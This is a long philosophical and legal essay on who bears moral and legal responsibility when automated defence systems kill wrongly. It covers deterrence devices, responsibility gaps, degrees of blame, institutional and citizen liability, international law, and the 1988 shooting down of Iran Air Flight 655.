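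Quinn's account has a similar difficulty. Copp points out in the *Introduction* to a collection on deterrence and disarmament that if a right to threaten always implied a right to carry out the threat, any justified system of nuclear deterrence would imply a right to nuclear retaliation. Quinn tried to avoid this conclusion, but Copp thinks the attempt commits Quinn to giving up the claim that the right to punish follows from the right to threaten.

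A state that defends nuclear retaliation on the grounds that the device saves more innocent people than it endangers needs a principle other than self-defence, such as Kavka's assumption that avoiding disaster can outweigh other duties. Cogley discusses a case from the philosopher David Boonin that has the same structure. In it, a state can deter more crime by threatening to punish offenders' children as well, and for each child it punishes, five other innocent people escape harm. Cogley replies that the principle behind self-defence permits shifting harm onto the person who made it unavoidable, but not onto a child, however many other people that would protect.

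If automatic retaliation would kill as many people as the attack itself, it has to more than halve the chance of attack before it saves any lives overall, even if it never fires by mistake. Suppose that an attack would kill 10 million people and retaliation another 10 million, and that without any threat of retaliation the chance of an attack is 2 per cent a year. Expected deaths are then 200,000 a year. If an automatic system halves the chance of attack, expected deaths are still 200,000, because each attack now kills twice as many people. In practice, the system also has to deter attacks better than submarines and human commanders already do, which is much harder.

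Farrell (1995), in *Deterrence and the Just Distribution of Harm*, adds that no actual device would harm only wrongdoers, and that everybody would know this. Its owner would have to justify both the wrongful deaths it caused and the fear and risk it imposed on people just by being switched on. A nuclear device would impose that fear and risk on millions of people every day, including those in the defender's own country, who could expect retaliation for any mistaken launch.

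### Where the wrong goes

Automation does remove one possible wrongdoer, because if a device fires after an attack and nobody could have stopped it, nobody chose at that moment to kill the people in the target city. MacIntosh considers whether the retaliation is an action at all, and suggests it can be part of a longer action that began when the owner adopted the device. A nation with a doomsday machine is responsible for what the machine does because the nation put it in place. MacIntosh compares the nation to a poisoner who repents after the victim has drunk the soup. There is no antidote, and the poisoner has still killed the victim.

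The comparison with the poisoner suggests that any wrong in automated retaliation is done when the system is switched on, rather than when it fires. But the poisoner meant the victim to die, while the owner of a deterrent hopes it will never fire. This difference matters morally, and it might clear the owner of wrongdoing if the device harmed only attackers. It matters less with nuclear weapons. An owner who aims a missile at a city deliberately endangers its residents in the hope of influencing their government, so their deaths can hardly be called a side effect.

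The decision to retaliate is also harder to get right when it is made before an attack, because the leaders who switch the device on know less than an officer would afterwards. They give up that information deliberately, so they need a better justification for the whole arrangement than the officer would need for a single launch. Their successors share the responsibility if they could turn the device off and choose to leave it on.

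### Whether to switch it off after an attack

Many devices could have an off switch, which would let someone choose whether to stop the attack once it has begun. Alexander describes a castle owner who comes home to find crocodiles attacking a forewarned trespasser in the moat and could call them off with a whistle. He leaves open whether the owner must blow it. On Farrell's reasoning, the owner should do so unless letting the attack continue would protect someone. The owner is in the same position as a person who has made an ordinary threat, and having warned the trespasser does not by itself justify his death.

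The duty to stop the device is stronger when it would kill people who threatened no one. If a nuclear counter-strike could only add to the dead, whoever holds the switch should stop it, even after a deliberate attack that has killed millions. The same applies if there is good reason to think the attack was a mistake. The case Lewis described is harder, because a limited reply might stop further attacks. Here too, nobody can tell from the device's settings whether a reply would do that, so the person at the switch should stop the automatic launch and leave any reply to commanders who can judge what it would achieve.

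Alexander noticed that such a duty creates an incentive to build machines with no whistle to stop them. But a device with a whistle can still deter attackers who expect a conscientious operator to use it, so the strategic objection to including one is weak. With *B* = 10 and *C* = 100, the deterrence inequality requires *r* to be at least 0.1. An attacker who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the operator will stop the launch still puts *r* at 0.2. The threat would fail only if the attacker were more than 90 per cent sure of the operator's restraint, and few governments would risk their survival by relying on that restraint.

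A switch that someone must find and press within minutes is still a poor safeguard, because the operator may be dead, cut off or in shock. Requiring a person to act before anything launches is safer, as with the coastal shield. According to Hoffman, Perimeter worked this way, since its command rockets launched only if the officers in the bunker decided to launch them.

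## How responsibility divides among many people and a machine

Everyone involved in the coastal shield, from the ministers to the operator, could truthfully say that they never decided to shoot at an airliner. Two distinct problems can make it hard to find a responsible person in such a case, and writers on autonomous weapons often confuse them. So many people may have contributed that nobody can tell who is responsible for what, or the machine may have done something that no person controlled or could have predicted.

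### Too many contributors, or nobody in control

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the name "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of tracing a government's decision to particular officials when many contribute to it. He rejected the usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everybody together, and argued for personal responsibility.

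*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) starts from the standard view that people are morally responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped to cause it, and if they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. In a large organisation, hardly anyone's act is enough to produce the outcome. Often nobody's act is necessary either, because a colleague would have done the same, and most people know only their own part of the work. Each person therefore has an excuse, even though the organisation has plainly done harm.

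Thompson thinks many of these excuses fail. An official who says "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is shifting responsibility to a colleague who could say the same, so accepting the excuse once means accepting it from everyone. Ignorance is also a poor excuse if the official should have known that mistakes of this kind were likely. The officers who wrote the shield's conditions needed to foresee only that aircraft sometimes descend steeply with a broken transponder, not this particular flight. But Thompson concedes that even after investigators have blamed each person as much as they deserve, the harm may be far greater than all the individual faults put together.

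Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for a different problem. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it, which requires the ability to predict and change its behaviour. A machine that learns changes its own rules while it is working, so neither its makers nor its users can still predict what it will do. It would therefore be unfair to blame either of them for the result, and it makes no sense to blame the machine.

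Robert Sparrow applied this reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyer that the aircraft might choose badly. The commander's orders did not determine the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow added that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

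The involvement of many people does not by itself create this kind of responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives the example of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had fallen asleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the ship's design made both mistakes more dangerous. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was working out how much responsibility each had.

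The coastal shield is more like the ferry than like Sparrow's aircraft. It applied three written conditions as the officers had set them, and anyone who had read those conditions could have predicted that it would fire at an aircraft like the one it fired at. The same is true of many automatic defence systems now in service. A shield that adjusted its own criteria for a hostile track after every engagement would be closer to the machine Matthias had in mind.

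### Whether the gap exists, and whether it matters

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that Matthias and Sparrow require too much control for responsibility. Suppose that a driver with epilepsy knows that a seizure is possible, drives anyway, then has one and injures a cyclist. Most people would hold the driver responsible for the injury because the driver knowingly took the risk, even though the driver could not steer during the seizure. A commander who switches on an autonomous weapon also knows that it may kill civilians, though not when or whom. On this view, a responsibility gap remains only if nobody could have foreseen the harm.

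This is convincing for a reckless commander but less so for a careful one. The driver could have taken a bus, whereas a commander who leaves the shield off may let a missile through. If foreseeing the general kind of accident is enough for responsibility, air-defence commanders are responsible for every mistaken shot, whatever precautions they took. The chapter softens this by treating a responsible person only as a candidate for blame or punishment, who may receive neither. But that leaves open the main moral question of which candidates deserve blame or punishment.

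In 2016, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller proposed that autonomous weapons, like bridges, should have to meet a required level of reliability, and that deaths beyond what this level guards against are accidents. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and weather. If it collapses under those, someone is at fault. If a once-in-a-century storm destroys it, and the community had reasonably decided not to pay for protection against such storms, perhaps nobody is. However, the people who decide how strong a bridge should be usually drive across it themselves. The airliner's passengers had no say in how many mistakes the cabinet would tolerate, so the ministers who set that limit still owe the passengers' families a justification.

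The chapter also argues that a gap in responsibility would not matter much. People hold one another responsible partly to prevent the wrong from being repeated, and a programmer may be able to do that by repairing the machine, without punishing anyone. They also do it to affirm that the victim's life had value, which a funeral can do too. *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility* (2024), a conference talk by the political scientist Mitja Sienknecht, starts from the opposite view, that using lethal force is ethically unacceptable when nobody can be blamed for wrongdoing.

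Experience with official inquiries supports Sienknecht's side, at least on prevention. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately blamed no individuals. One of its chairs later explained that a list of names would have torn the commission apart and destroyed its credibility. Thompson argues that this made the report a worse guide for future officials, because it did not identify which decisions had been failures of duty. A programmer can repair the shield's software after the airliner incident, but somebody first has to want the repair, pay for it, and admit that the old settings were wrong.

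### How much each person contributed

To compare the contributors, investigators could begin with causation. The usual test asks whether the outcome would have happened without a particular act. If all seven ministers voted for the shield, this test implies that none of them caused its approval, since any one of them could have voted against it and lost. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this result by asking how many other things would have had to be different before one act became decisive. If the smallest such number is *k*, the act's degree of responsibility is

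1 / (*k* + 1).

An act that was not a cause at all has a degree of 0.

The cabinet needs four votes out of seven. After a 7–0 vote, three other ministers would have to change sides before any one minister's vote in favour became decisive, so *k* is 3 and each minister's degree of responsibility is 1/4. After a 4–3 vote, each of the four in favour is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1, while the three opponents have 0.

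| Cabinet vote | Other votes that must change (*k*) | Degree for each minister in favour | Total for all ministers in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 5–2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| 6–1 | 2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 7–0 | 3 | 1/4 | 1.75 |

The degree of responsibility measures how close one act came to deciding the outcome. Several people can be decisive at once. For example, if it takes four people to lift a piano, it stays on the floor when any one of them lets go. The degrees are therefore not shares of a fixed amount, as the totals in the last column show.

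Suppose that two radars were tracking the airliner and that either track alone would have made the shield fire. Removing one track makes the other decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. These degrees are not shares, although they add up to one here, as they always do when each of several causes would have been enough alone. This assumes that the two tracks triggered the launch together. If one track arrived first and triggered the launch, it still has a degree of 1/2, but the later one has 0. In Chockler and Halpern's example, two children with perfect aim throw rocks at a bottle, and only the child whose rock arrives first breaks it.

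These figures do not measure blame. The operator's failure to press the button has a degree of 1, because pressing it would have saved everyone aboard. The aircraft's broken transponder also has a degree of 1, although nobody would blame a transponder. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their measure leaves out people's intentions and the alternatives they had, both of which matter morally. Nor is a low degree an excuse. Each minister in a cabinet of 21 that voted unanimously would have a degree of 1/11, so if a lower degree meant less guilt, a prime minister could more than halve each minister's guilt by enlarging the cabinet from 7 to 21.

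Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which depends on what a person knew. It is the degree of responsibility the person should have expected to have, averaged over the situations that seemed possible beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner without knowing which of them has the only live bullets. The marksman with the live bullets is fully responsible for the death and the others are not responsible at all, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

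Suppose a minister knows that the cabinet is split over the shield and that this vote will decide the matter. The minister believes there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the shield will ever destroy an airliner, so the minister's degree of blame for the deaths is 0.0001. If the officers' briefing put the chance at 1 in 50 and the minister did not read it, it seems fairer to use the officers' figure, which gives 0.02, or 200 times as much. Chockler and Halpern note that legal arguments often depend on what people should have known. Even at the higher figure, whether the vote was wrong also depends on how likely a missile attack was and what else could have stopped it.

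People also tend to pick out whatever was abnormal as "the" cause of an accident. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers a refined definition of causation that accounts for this, and Thompson makes a similar point about officials. An executive who neglected a duty may be one of the most important causes of a disaster, even if the workers on the spot contributed more to it. An engineer who skipped a required test of the shield would therefore be a better candidate for blame than an operator who followed the procedure, even though both were decisive.

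### When the cabinet itself is to blame

Some philosophers hold that the cabinet itself can be to blame. Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation can be a moral person, because its internal rules turn the acts of its staff into decisions of the corporation. Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a more detailed theory in *Group Agency* (2011), in which a group is fit to bear responsibility if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the evidence about its options, and controls which one it takes.

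Their best-known argument is that a group's judgement can differ from that of most of its members. Suppose three ministers must decide whether to put the shield in automatic mode. They agree that they should do so only if an attack is likely and the software can reliably tell missiles from airliners.

| | Is an attack likely? | Is the software reliable? | Use automatic mode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
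| Minister B | Yes | No | No |
| Minister C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the ministers vote directly on automatic mode, they reject it by two to one. But if they vote on each condition separately and follow the results, both conditions pass and the committee approves the mode. If there were three conditions and each minister doubted a different one, the committee could approve a mode that every member rejects.

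Committees do work like this, because they have to give reasons and make decisions consistent with them. If the shield destroys an airliner, B and C can say they opposed automatic mode, while A can say the committee's findings supported it. List and Pettit conclude that blaming only individuals would mean no one is held responsible for some wrongs, and would encourage people to set up groups to escape blame.

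The example does not clear the ministers, though, because they chose the voting procedure, and B and C could have objected when they saw where it was leading. Thompson also thinks philosophers have spent too much effort on whether organisations are moral agents. A government can fine an organisation and make it pay compensation either way, and individuals ultimately bear the cost. If only the cabinet is to blame, either all its members are equally guilty or none of them is, whether or not they read the briefing.

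Erskine thinks that most states can bear responsibility as groups, and that bodies such as NATO may be able to. But an informal "coalition of the willing" has no formal procedure for deliberating and acting as a body, so responsibility for what it does remains with its members. Several states could therefore build a shared defence system without creating any group that could be held responsible for it. They would need to agree beforehand which government is responsible for a shot that one country's radar triggers and another country's battery fires.

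### Sharing an end

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) accepts that responsibility can be collective but thinks that individuals hold all of it. In his account, people act jointly when each intentionally does a part, correctly believing that together they will achieve an end they all share. Each has that end only because the others do too. Each is responsible for his or her own part and, jointly with the others, for the outcome.

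Miller's example is a drone strike. A soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts study close-up video and confirm it, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. The analysts only establish a fact and the operator only fires, but they share the end of killing the man if and only if he is laying a bomb. All of them are jointly responsible for his death. A machine in the analysts' place could not be jointly responsible, because it has only the goals people programmed into it and cannot share an end with anyone.

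A policy note by Miller (2025), *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, applies this to a warship whose automatic air defence has a human on the loop. The commanders who chose to deploy it are jointly responsible for the results, and the operator is responsible for failing to stop it when the procedures require that. The ship in this example is at war with no civilians nearby, and Miller thinks states should generally not use such weapons outside a theatre of war. By that standard, the people who left the coastal shield on automatic beside a civil air route in peacetime had made a serious mistake before the airliner took off.

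Joint responsibility still holds individuals responsible, and it explains why the ministers cannot simply blame the operator. How far it extends is less clear. The cabinet, the officers and the company shared the end of destroying missiles heading for the coast, but nobody intended to destroy an airliner. Miller responds by extending responsibility to people who knew or should have known of the danger, including designers and manufacturers, though that relies on foresight more than on the shared end. An engineer who wrote a noise filter for weather radars, which the company later reused in the shield, may not have foreseen the danger or shared the end.

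Miller also says little about how to weigh one participant's responsibility against another's. He allows that an operator under orders may have diminished responsibility but doesn't say by how much, which would be useful to know because the operator had fifteen seconds and the ministers presumably had months.

### Responsibility that institutions assign in advance

A third approach is to assign responsibility beforehand, instead of looking for existing responsibility in groups or individuals. Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, calls this a political conception of responsibility, in which institutions distribute responsibility much as they distribute income and taxes in John Rawls's theory of justice.

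Smith gives three arguments for leaving this to institutions. It is unfair to expect a commander to follow calculations that are faster than any person can think. Institutions choose the machines, which shape what soldiers can see and do, so institutions need moral rules of their own. And some values, such as public trust and legitimate authority to fight, exist only if institutions sustain them. As an example of institutional failure, Smith mentions that defence consultants test tactics and help decide what equipment to buy using simulations that include no civilians.

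If responsibility is something to distribute, different people can bear it in different ways. The company that built a weapon might owe compensation, the commander who used it might lose a promotion, and other people might face prosecution or public criticism. To find a fair distribution, Smith asks which rules people would choose if they did not know what position they would occupy in the system. They would like rules that protect generals and company directors, since they might turn out to be one. But they might equally be the young lieutenant at the console, so they would also want those above the lieutenant to answer for the quality of the machine.

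This seems a sensible way to spread the burden, and it would probably lead to better shields. But the positions Smith describes all belong to people inside the defence system, and none belongs to a passenger on a foreign airliner. Ministers, officers and directors could agree on rules that were fair among themselves but too lenient on all of them. The test works better if the people choosing the rules might also turn out to be passengers. Distributing penalties fairly also doesn't establish who was at fault, and a lieutenant who loses a promotion will want to know what he or she did wrong.

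Sienknecht, in *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, proposes that somebody should agree to take responsibility for the machine in decisions on the resort to force. Under proxy responsibility, one actor takes responsibility for the decisions of another actor or a machine that cannot bear it. The proposal would add an AI oversight body to the decision process so that there are individuals who can take on this role.

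A proxy of this kind could easily become a scapegoat, an official whose job is to resign when something goes wrong. A proxy can fairly take responsibility for a machine only if they can influence what it does. Thompson proposes a similar remedy for the problem of many hands. He wants governments to name overseers who must watch for faults in an organisation's design and correct them or recommend corrections, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they do not. These overseers must be free from pressure and know the organisation well. Thompson admits that these requirements conflict, because the people who know an organisation best have usually worked there for years and have friends there.

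An oversight body for the coastal shield would need to see the officers' conditions and the test results, and have the power to switch off automatic mode. If its seven members had that power, they would deserve blame for leaving automatic mode on beside a civil air route; otherwise, they would only add to the number of people involved who had not decided to shoot at an airliner.

### Developers, integrators and suppliers

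Somebody also has to fit the machine into the organisation that uses it. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, call the people who do this integrators, and distinguish them from the developers who build an AI system and the users who rely on it. After a failure, people usually look for a design fault or a user's error and overlook the integrators. The paper is about AI that advises leaders on whether to go to war, but the distinction also applies to automated weapons.

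Japanese codes in the Second World War illustrate what integrators do. Even when the mathematics behind a code is excellent, its users can still reveal what it means. In 1942 the Japanese navy kept using the same codeword for a place it planned to attack. American codebreakers suspected the place was Midway, so they had a false message sent about a water shortage there. The Japanese then reported that the place with that codeword was short of water. Better training and different procedures would have prevented this, and arranging those is an integrator's job.

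Someone likewise had to connect the coastal shield's radar to its launchers and choose what would appear on the operator's screen. If the airliner's flight plan was on a computer in the civil aviation office but not on that screen, neither the radar engineers nor the operator did anything wrong.

But integrators often have little power. Politicians and generals can overrule them, or dismiss them if they are outside contractors, and Müller and colleagues point out that people in that position tend to keep quiet about problems. Müller and colleagues recommend special training, clear written standards and required discussions between integrators and users. An integrator who warned the ministry in writing and was overruled has a much better excuse than one who said nothing. The warning also leaves the official who overruled it with a much weaker excuse.

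In February 2026 the US defence department and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disagreed publicly over what a supplier is responsible for. The department wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence and that the government, not companies, should make military decisions. But he said that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons and that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that endangered American soldiers and civilians.

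The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it would not let any company dictate the terms on which it made operational decisions. The next day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company said it would challenge the designation in court.

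The department's argument is about who should decide. Voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon but not a company's directors, so it would be worrying if a supplier could veto particular operations. Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly about reliability, which a supplier usually understands better than its customer. The two arguments are largely compatible. A government can be fully responsible for how it uses a weapon while the supplier answers for what it knew about the product, whether it told the buyer, and whether it sold the product for a use it believed was unsafe.

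A contract that allows every lawful use doesn't settle whether the supplier is responsible for harm, because a lawful use can still be unsafe. Miller argues that a manufacturer that knows a weapon is unpredictable shares responsibility for the harm the weapon does, even if the buyer also knew. Refusing to sell is a weak safeguard if the buyer can go to a less careful supplier, and a company may do more good by insisting on tests. That is a reason to weigh the consequences of refusing, but it cannot excuse a sale that the company thinks is dangerous. Using it that way would rely on the excuse that someone else would have done it, which Thompson rejects.

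### Whom people actually blame

Psychologists and economists have tested how people divide blame. In 2010 Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado asked people to judge how far each member of a team was responsible for its result. The participants' ratings followed Chockler and Halpern's measure more closely than a simple test of whether the result depended on that member. So people seem to blame someone less when others would also have had to act differently to change the result, though this is a doubtful basis for moral blame.

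In a 2015 survey experiment, James Igoe Walsh asked whether autonomous weapons would let leaders escape responsibility. When such a weapon caused harm, participants still held political and military leaders responsible, along with the weapon's designers and programmers. This fits the moral theories fairly well, since participants held more people responsible without excusing anyone.

Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz (2019) asked participants to consider a choice between launching a missile at a terrorist compound, which would put a child's life at risk, and cancelling the strike, which would risk a terrorist attack. The decision-maker was a human drone pilot for some participants and an AI or an autonomous drone for others. Of those who read about the AI, 72 per cent were comfortable making moral judgements about it, compared with 51 per cent of those who read about the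 drone. More than 80 per cent of these comfortable participants thought that the decision-maker should launch, whether it was a human or a machine. But they blamed humans and machines differently depending on whether the decision-maker launched or cancelled the strike. The researchers think this is because people see a human pilot as part of a chain of command, which can justify the pilot's actions, and are less ready to see a machine that way.

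So a large share of the public will blame a machine that, on Erskine's and Miller's accounts, cannot be to blame. This matters because it can reduce the blame placed on people. Markus Kneer and Markus Christen (2024) gave participants in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's case, and found that they were quite willing to hold the autonomous weapon morally responsible and partly excused the humans who worked with it.

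Experiments with real money suggest why a leader might welcome delegating a decision. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher (2012) let one player either divide 20 points equally among four people or give 9 each to themselves and a second player and 1 each to the other two. The first player could also leave the choice to the second. When the two who received less could punish the others, they mostly punished whoever had made the final choice. Players understood this, and a little over half of them delegated when punishment was possible, compared with fewer than one in five when it was not. In a later laboratory experiment, Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl (2022) found that people escaped punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person.

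These games are played for a few coins, and the surveys describe imaginary weapons, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen after a real disaster. But they support Erskine's warning that leaders and soldiers who rely on a machine may misplace responsibility by treating the machine as the one that decides. This error goes further than automation bias because it concerns who must answer for the decision, as well as whether the machine is right. A general who says that the system selected the target may sincerely feel less responsible for the strike. Erskine objects that sharing a task need not reduce anyone's responsibility, and cannot do so if the other party is a machine that is unable to bear any.

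The blame may also fall on the person who had the least control. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disasters, warns that unless an organisation sets out clearly who answers for what, people tend to blame the operator nearest to the system. Researchers call that operator a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the rest. In the shield case, investigators would find the operator's name on that night's duty roster and see from the log that nobody pressed the button, but they would need much longer to find out who had decided that fifteen seconds was enough.

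### What citizens owe for a shield they voted for

The ministers acted for the whole society, so its citizens may owe something too. Erskine follows the philosopher Michael Walzer in holding that citizens of liberal democracies should try to elect governments that will not fight unjust wars, and should protest if their government fights one. It is harder to say whether citizens must also pay for a wrong their state has already done. Suppose the coastal state has three million adults and pays 600 million euros to the passengers' families. This costs each adult 200 euros on average, including some who marched against the shield.

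Anna Stilz argued in *Collective Responsibility and the State* (2011) that citizens of a democratic state should share its liabilities. A democratic state that protects its citizens' basic rights and gives them a say acts with their authority, even when they disagree with a particular decision. This is because they need such a state to live together as free people. Stilz distinguishes sharply between liability and guilt, so a citizen who marched against the state's decision owes money but has done nothing wrong. The subjects of a dictator do not owe money on this account.

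Stilz's argument explains why the opponents cannot disown their share of the liability whenever they lose a vote. It is weaker for decisions a government hides. American voters in 1964 had a say in who governed them, but not in the nuclear pre-delegation, whose existence Johnson had denied. One can reply that they authorised the state and not each of its policies, but this seems to imply that a state could do almost anything in its citizens' name as long as it kept holding elections.

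In *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021), Avia Pasternak argues that people who intentionally take part in their state, by obeying its laws, paying its taxes and thinking of themselves as members, share in what it does and should accept part of the cost. One objection is that people who do not pay their taxes may go to prison. Pasternak answers that taking part can be genuine even when it is unavoidable, provided that people do not regard their membership as forced on them. Members of an oppressed minority may well regard it that way, and they would then have a good claim to pay less or nothing.

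On both accounts, citizens mainly owe compensation after a disaster. They are to blame only if they did something more, such as supporting a shield they knew to be dangerous. The passengers' families can receive compensation even if no citizen was at fault, and they would still be entitled to ask which ministers and officers were at fault.

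## What the law says when an automatic defence strikes wrongly

The families of the airliner's passengers could seek compensation from the coastal state under the law of state responsibility. Their own government would normally bring the claim. It would have to show that the shot was the coastal state's act and broke an international rule. The coastal state could reply that it had taken enough care or had an excuse. If neither reply succeeded, the two governments would still have to settle what the coastal state owed.

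Most of the relevant rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, but lawyers generally treat them as stating customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states.

### Whose act it was

Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct that counts as its own breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of its armed forces counts as its own, even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. So the strike would count as the coastal state's conduct even if the officers had set wider firing conditions than the cabinet intended. It would also count if nobody chose the target, because members of the armed forces switched the shield on. A legal analysis in the humanitarian journal Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) applies the same principle to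 wrongful acts that involve AI. The legal scholar Pacholska argues that military AI may make it harder to hold individuals responsible but raises no special problem for holding states responsible.

Responsibility is harder to establish when states share a defence. If several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, Article 47 lets the injured state claim against each of them, though it cannot recover more than it lost. But suppose two allies' batteries both hit the airliner, and either hit would have destroyed it. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* that international courts mostly use the "but for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the act. Each ally could argue that the other's missile would have destroyed the airliner anyway. Some scholars prefer to ask whether an act was a necessary part of a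 set of conditions that together were enough to cause the harm. Both allies would meet that test, but Buchan finds little sign that international courts have adopted it.

### Which rules protect the airliner

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force against other states, and Article 51 makes an exception for self-defence against an armed attack. *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026) explains that the International Court of Justice counts only force of serious scale and effects as an armed attack, while the United States treats any use of force as one. Some scholars also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to begin, if there is no time to try anything else. In every case the response must be necessary and proportionate.

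An airliner that has lost cabin pressure is not attacking anyone, so the coastal state would have to rely on its mistaken belief that a missile was coming. Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, also requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, although it does not change their rights under the UN Charter. If the two states were already at war, international humanitarian law would also require their armed forces to distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military gain, and take feasible precautions.

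Roscini thinks that AI may help detect an incoming attack but doubts that programmers could translate necessity and proportionality into code, because both depend heavily on context. For example, firing the coastal shield was necessary only if a milder measure, such as telephoning the air traffic controllers across the water, would have failed. The shield could only fire or hold fire, so the officers who wrote its conditions for firing had ruled out a call before the flight took off.

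### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, where the US Navy was protecting tankers during the Iran-Iraq War. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) uses witness accounts and recordings from the ship's Aegis system to reconstruct what followed. At 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late, an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian air force also used. Standing guidance required American ships to label every aircraft leaving Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Intelligence officers had warned of an attack that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas.

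In the next seven minutes the crew came to believe in an aircraft quite unlike the one on their instruments.

| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | The code that the control tower had assigned | A military code that Iranian F-14s used |
| Height at firing | Above 12,000 feet and climbing | Descending, at 6,000 to 8,000 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Up to 450 knots |
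| Route | Inside its air corridor | Turning out of the corridor to attack |

The military code appeared briefly on one operator's device. The operator had left the device trained on the airfield at Bandar Abbas after the Airbus moved away, so the code may have come from another aircraft on the ground there. From then on, most of the team believed the contact was an F-14. One officer stood up and said it might be an airliner, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand in acknowledgement. The ship sent nine radio warnings over two distress channels, and the Airbus answered none.

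Rogers had permission to fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles. He waited, because it was giving off none of the radar signals he expected from a fighter. Most of his attention was on the gunboats, and one of the ship's guns had jammed. In the last half-minute, a petty officer called out that the aircraft was descending. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed this on without checking the read-out in front of him, which showed it climbing. The large screens Rogers used could not show height. Navy medical experts thought that stress had led the petty officer to interpret what he saw to match the attack he expected.

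He turned the firing key at 10:24:05. Two missiles hit the Airbus at 13,500 feet, and all 290 people aboard died. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had already judged the aircraft harmless, and two of his crew had identified it as a passenger flight.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the inquiry had contradicted all three claims. Crowe accepted the findings but defended Captain Rogers, arguing that he had acted reasonably given what he had heard. Crowe also argued that Iran bore the main responsibility because its gunboats had started the fight and its controllers had let an airliner fly into it. In 1992 he acknowledged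 on television that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters when it fired, which makes it harder to blame Iran.

Crowe also wrote that Aegis had performed as designed and had never been meant to identify types of aircraft. He argued that the F-14 error made little difference, since without it the contact would have remained "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If he was right, the standing guidance had largely determined Rogers's response before the aircraft took off. An automatic system would not necessarily have spared the Airbus. One that followed a rule to fire at any unresponsive aircraft closing on the ship from Iran would have destroyed it too, even with perfect data on its height. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, said that he would have the guidance corrected.

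Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, arguing mainly that the Americans had fired deliberately. Buchan reports that Iran also argued that if it was a mistake, it was so grossly negligent and reckless that the shooting was just as unlawful. The United States suggested that a mistake about whether an attack was under way might not break the law, and Britain, France, Italy, West Germany, Japan, Argentina and Brazil seemed to agree. The court never ruled, because the two governments settled.

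### How much care is enough

Neither the Charter nor the Articles set a standard of care for mistaken self-defence. The most demanding possible standard is strict liability, under which every mistaken shot is unlawful, however careful the state has been. The wording of Article 51 gives this some support, since it allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and no armed attack had occurred over the Gulf.

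Deeks, who has studied the question for automatic systems, tentatively favours a standard of good faith and objective reasonableness. Officials would have to honestly believe the force is lawful, and a reasonable state with the same information would have to be able to believe it too. She relies partly on what governments said about Flight 655 and partly on the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, who would excuse an honest and reasonable mistake in some sudden emergencies. She admits there is very little practice to go on.

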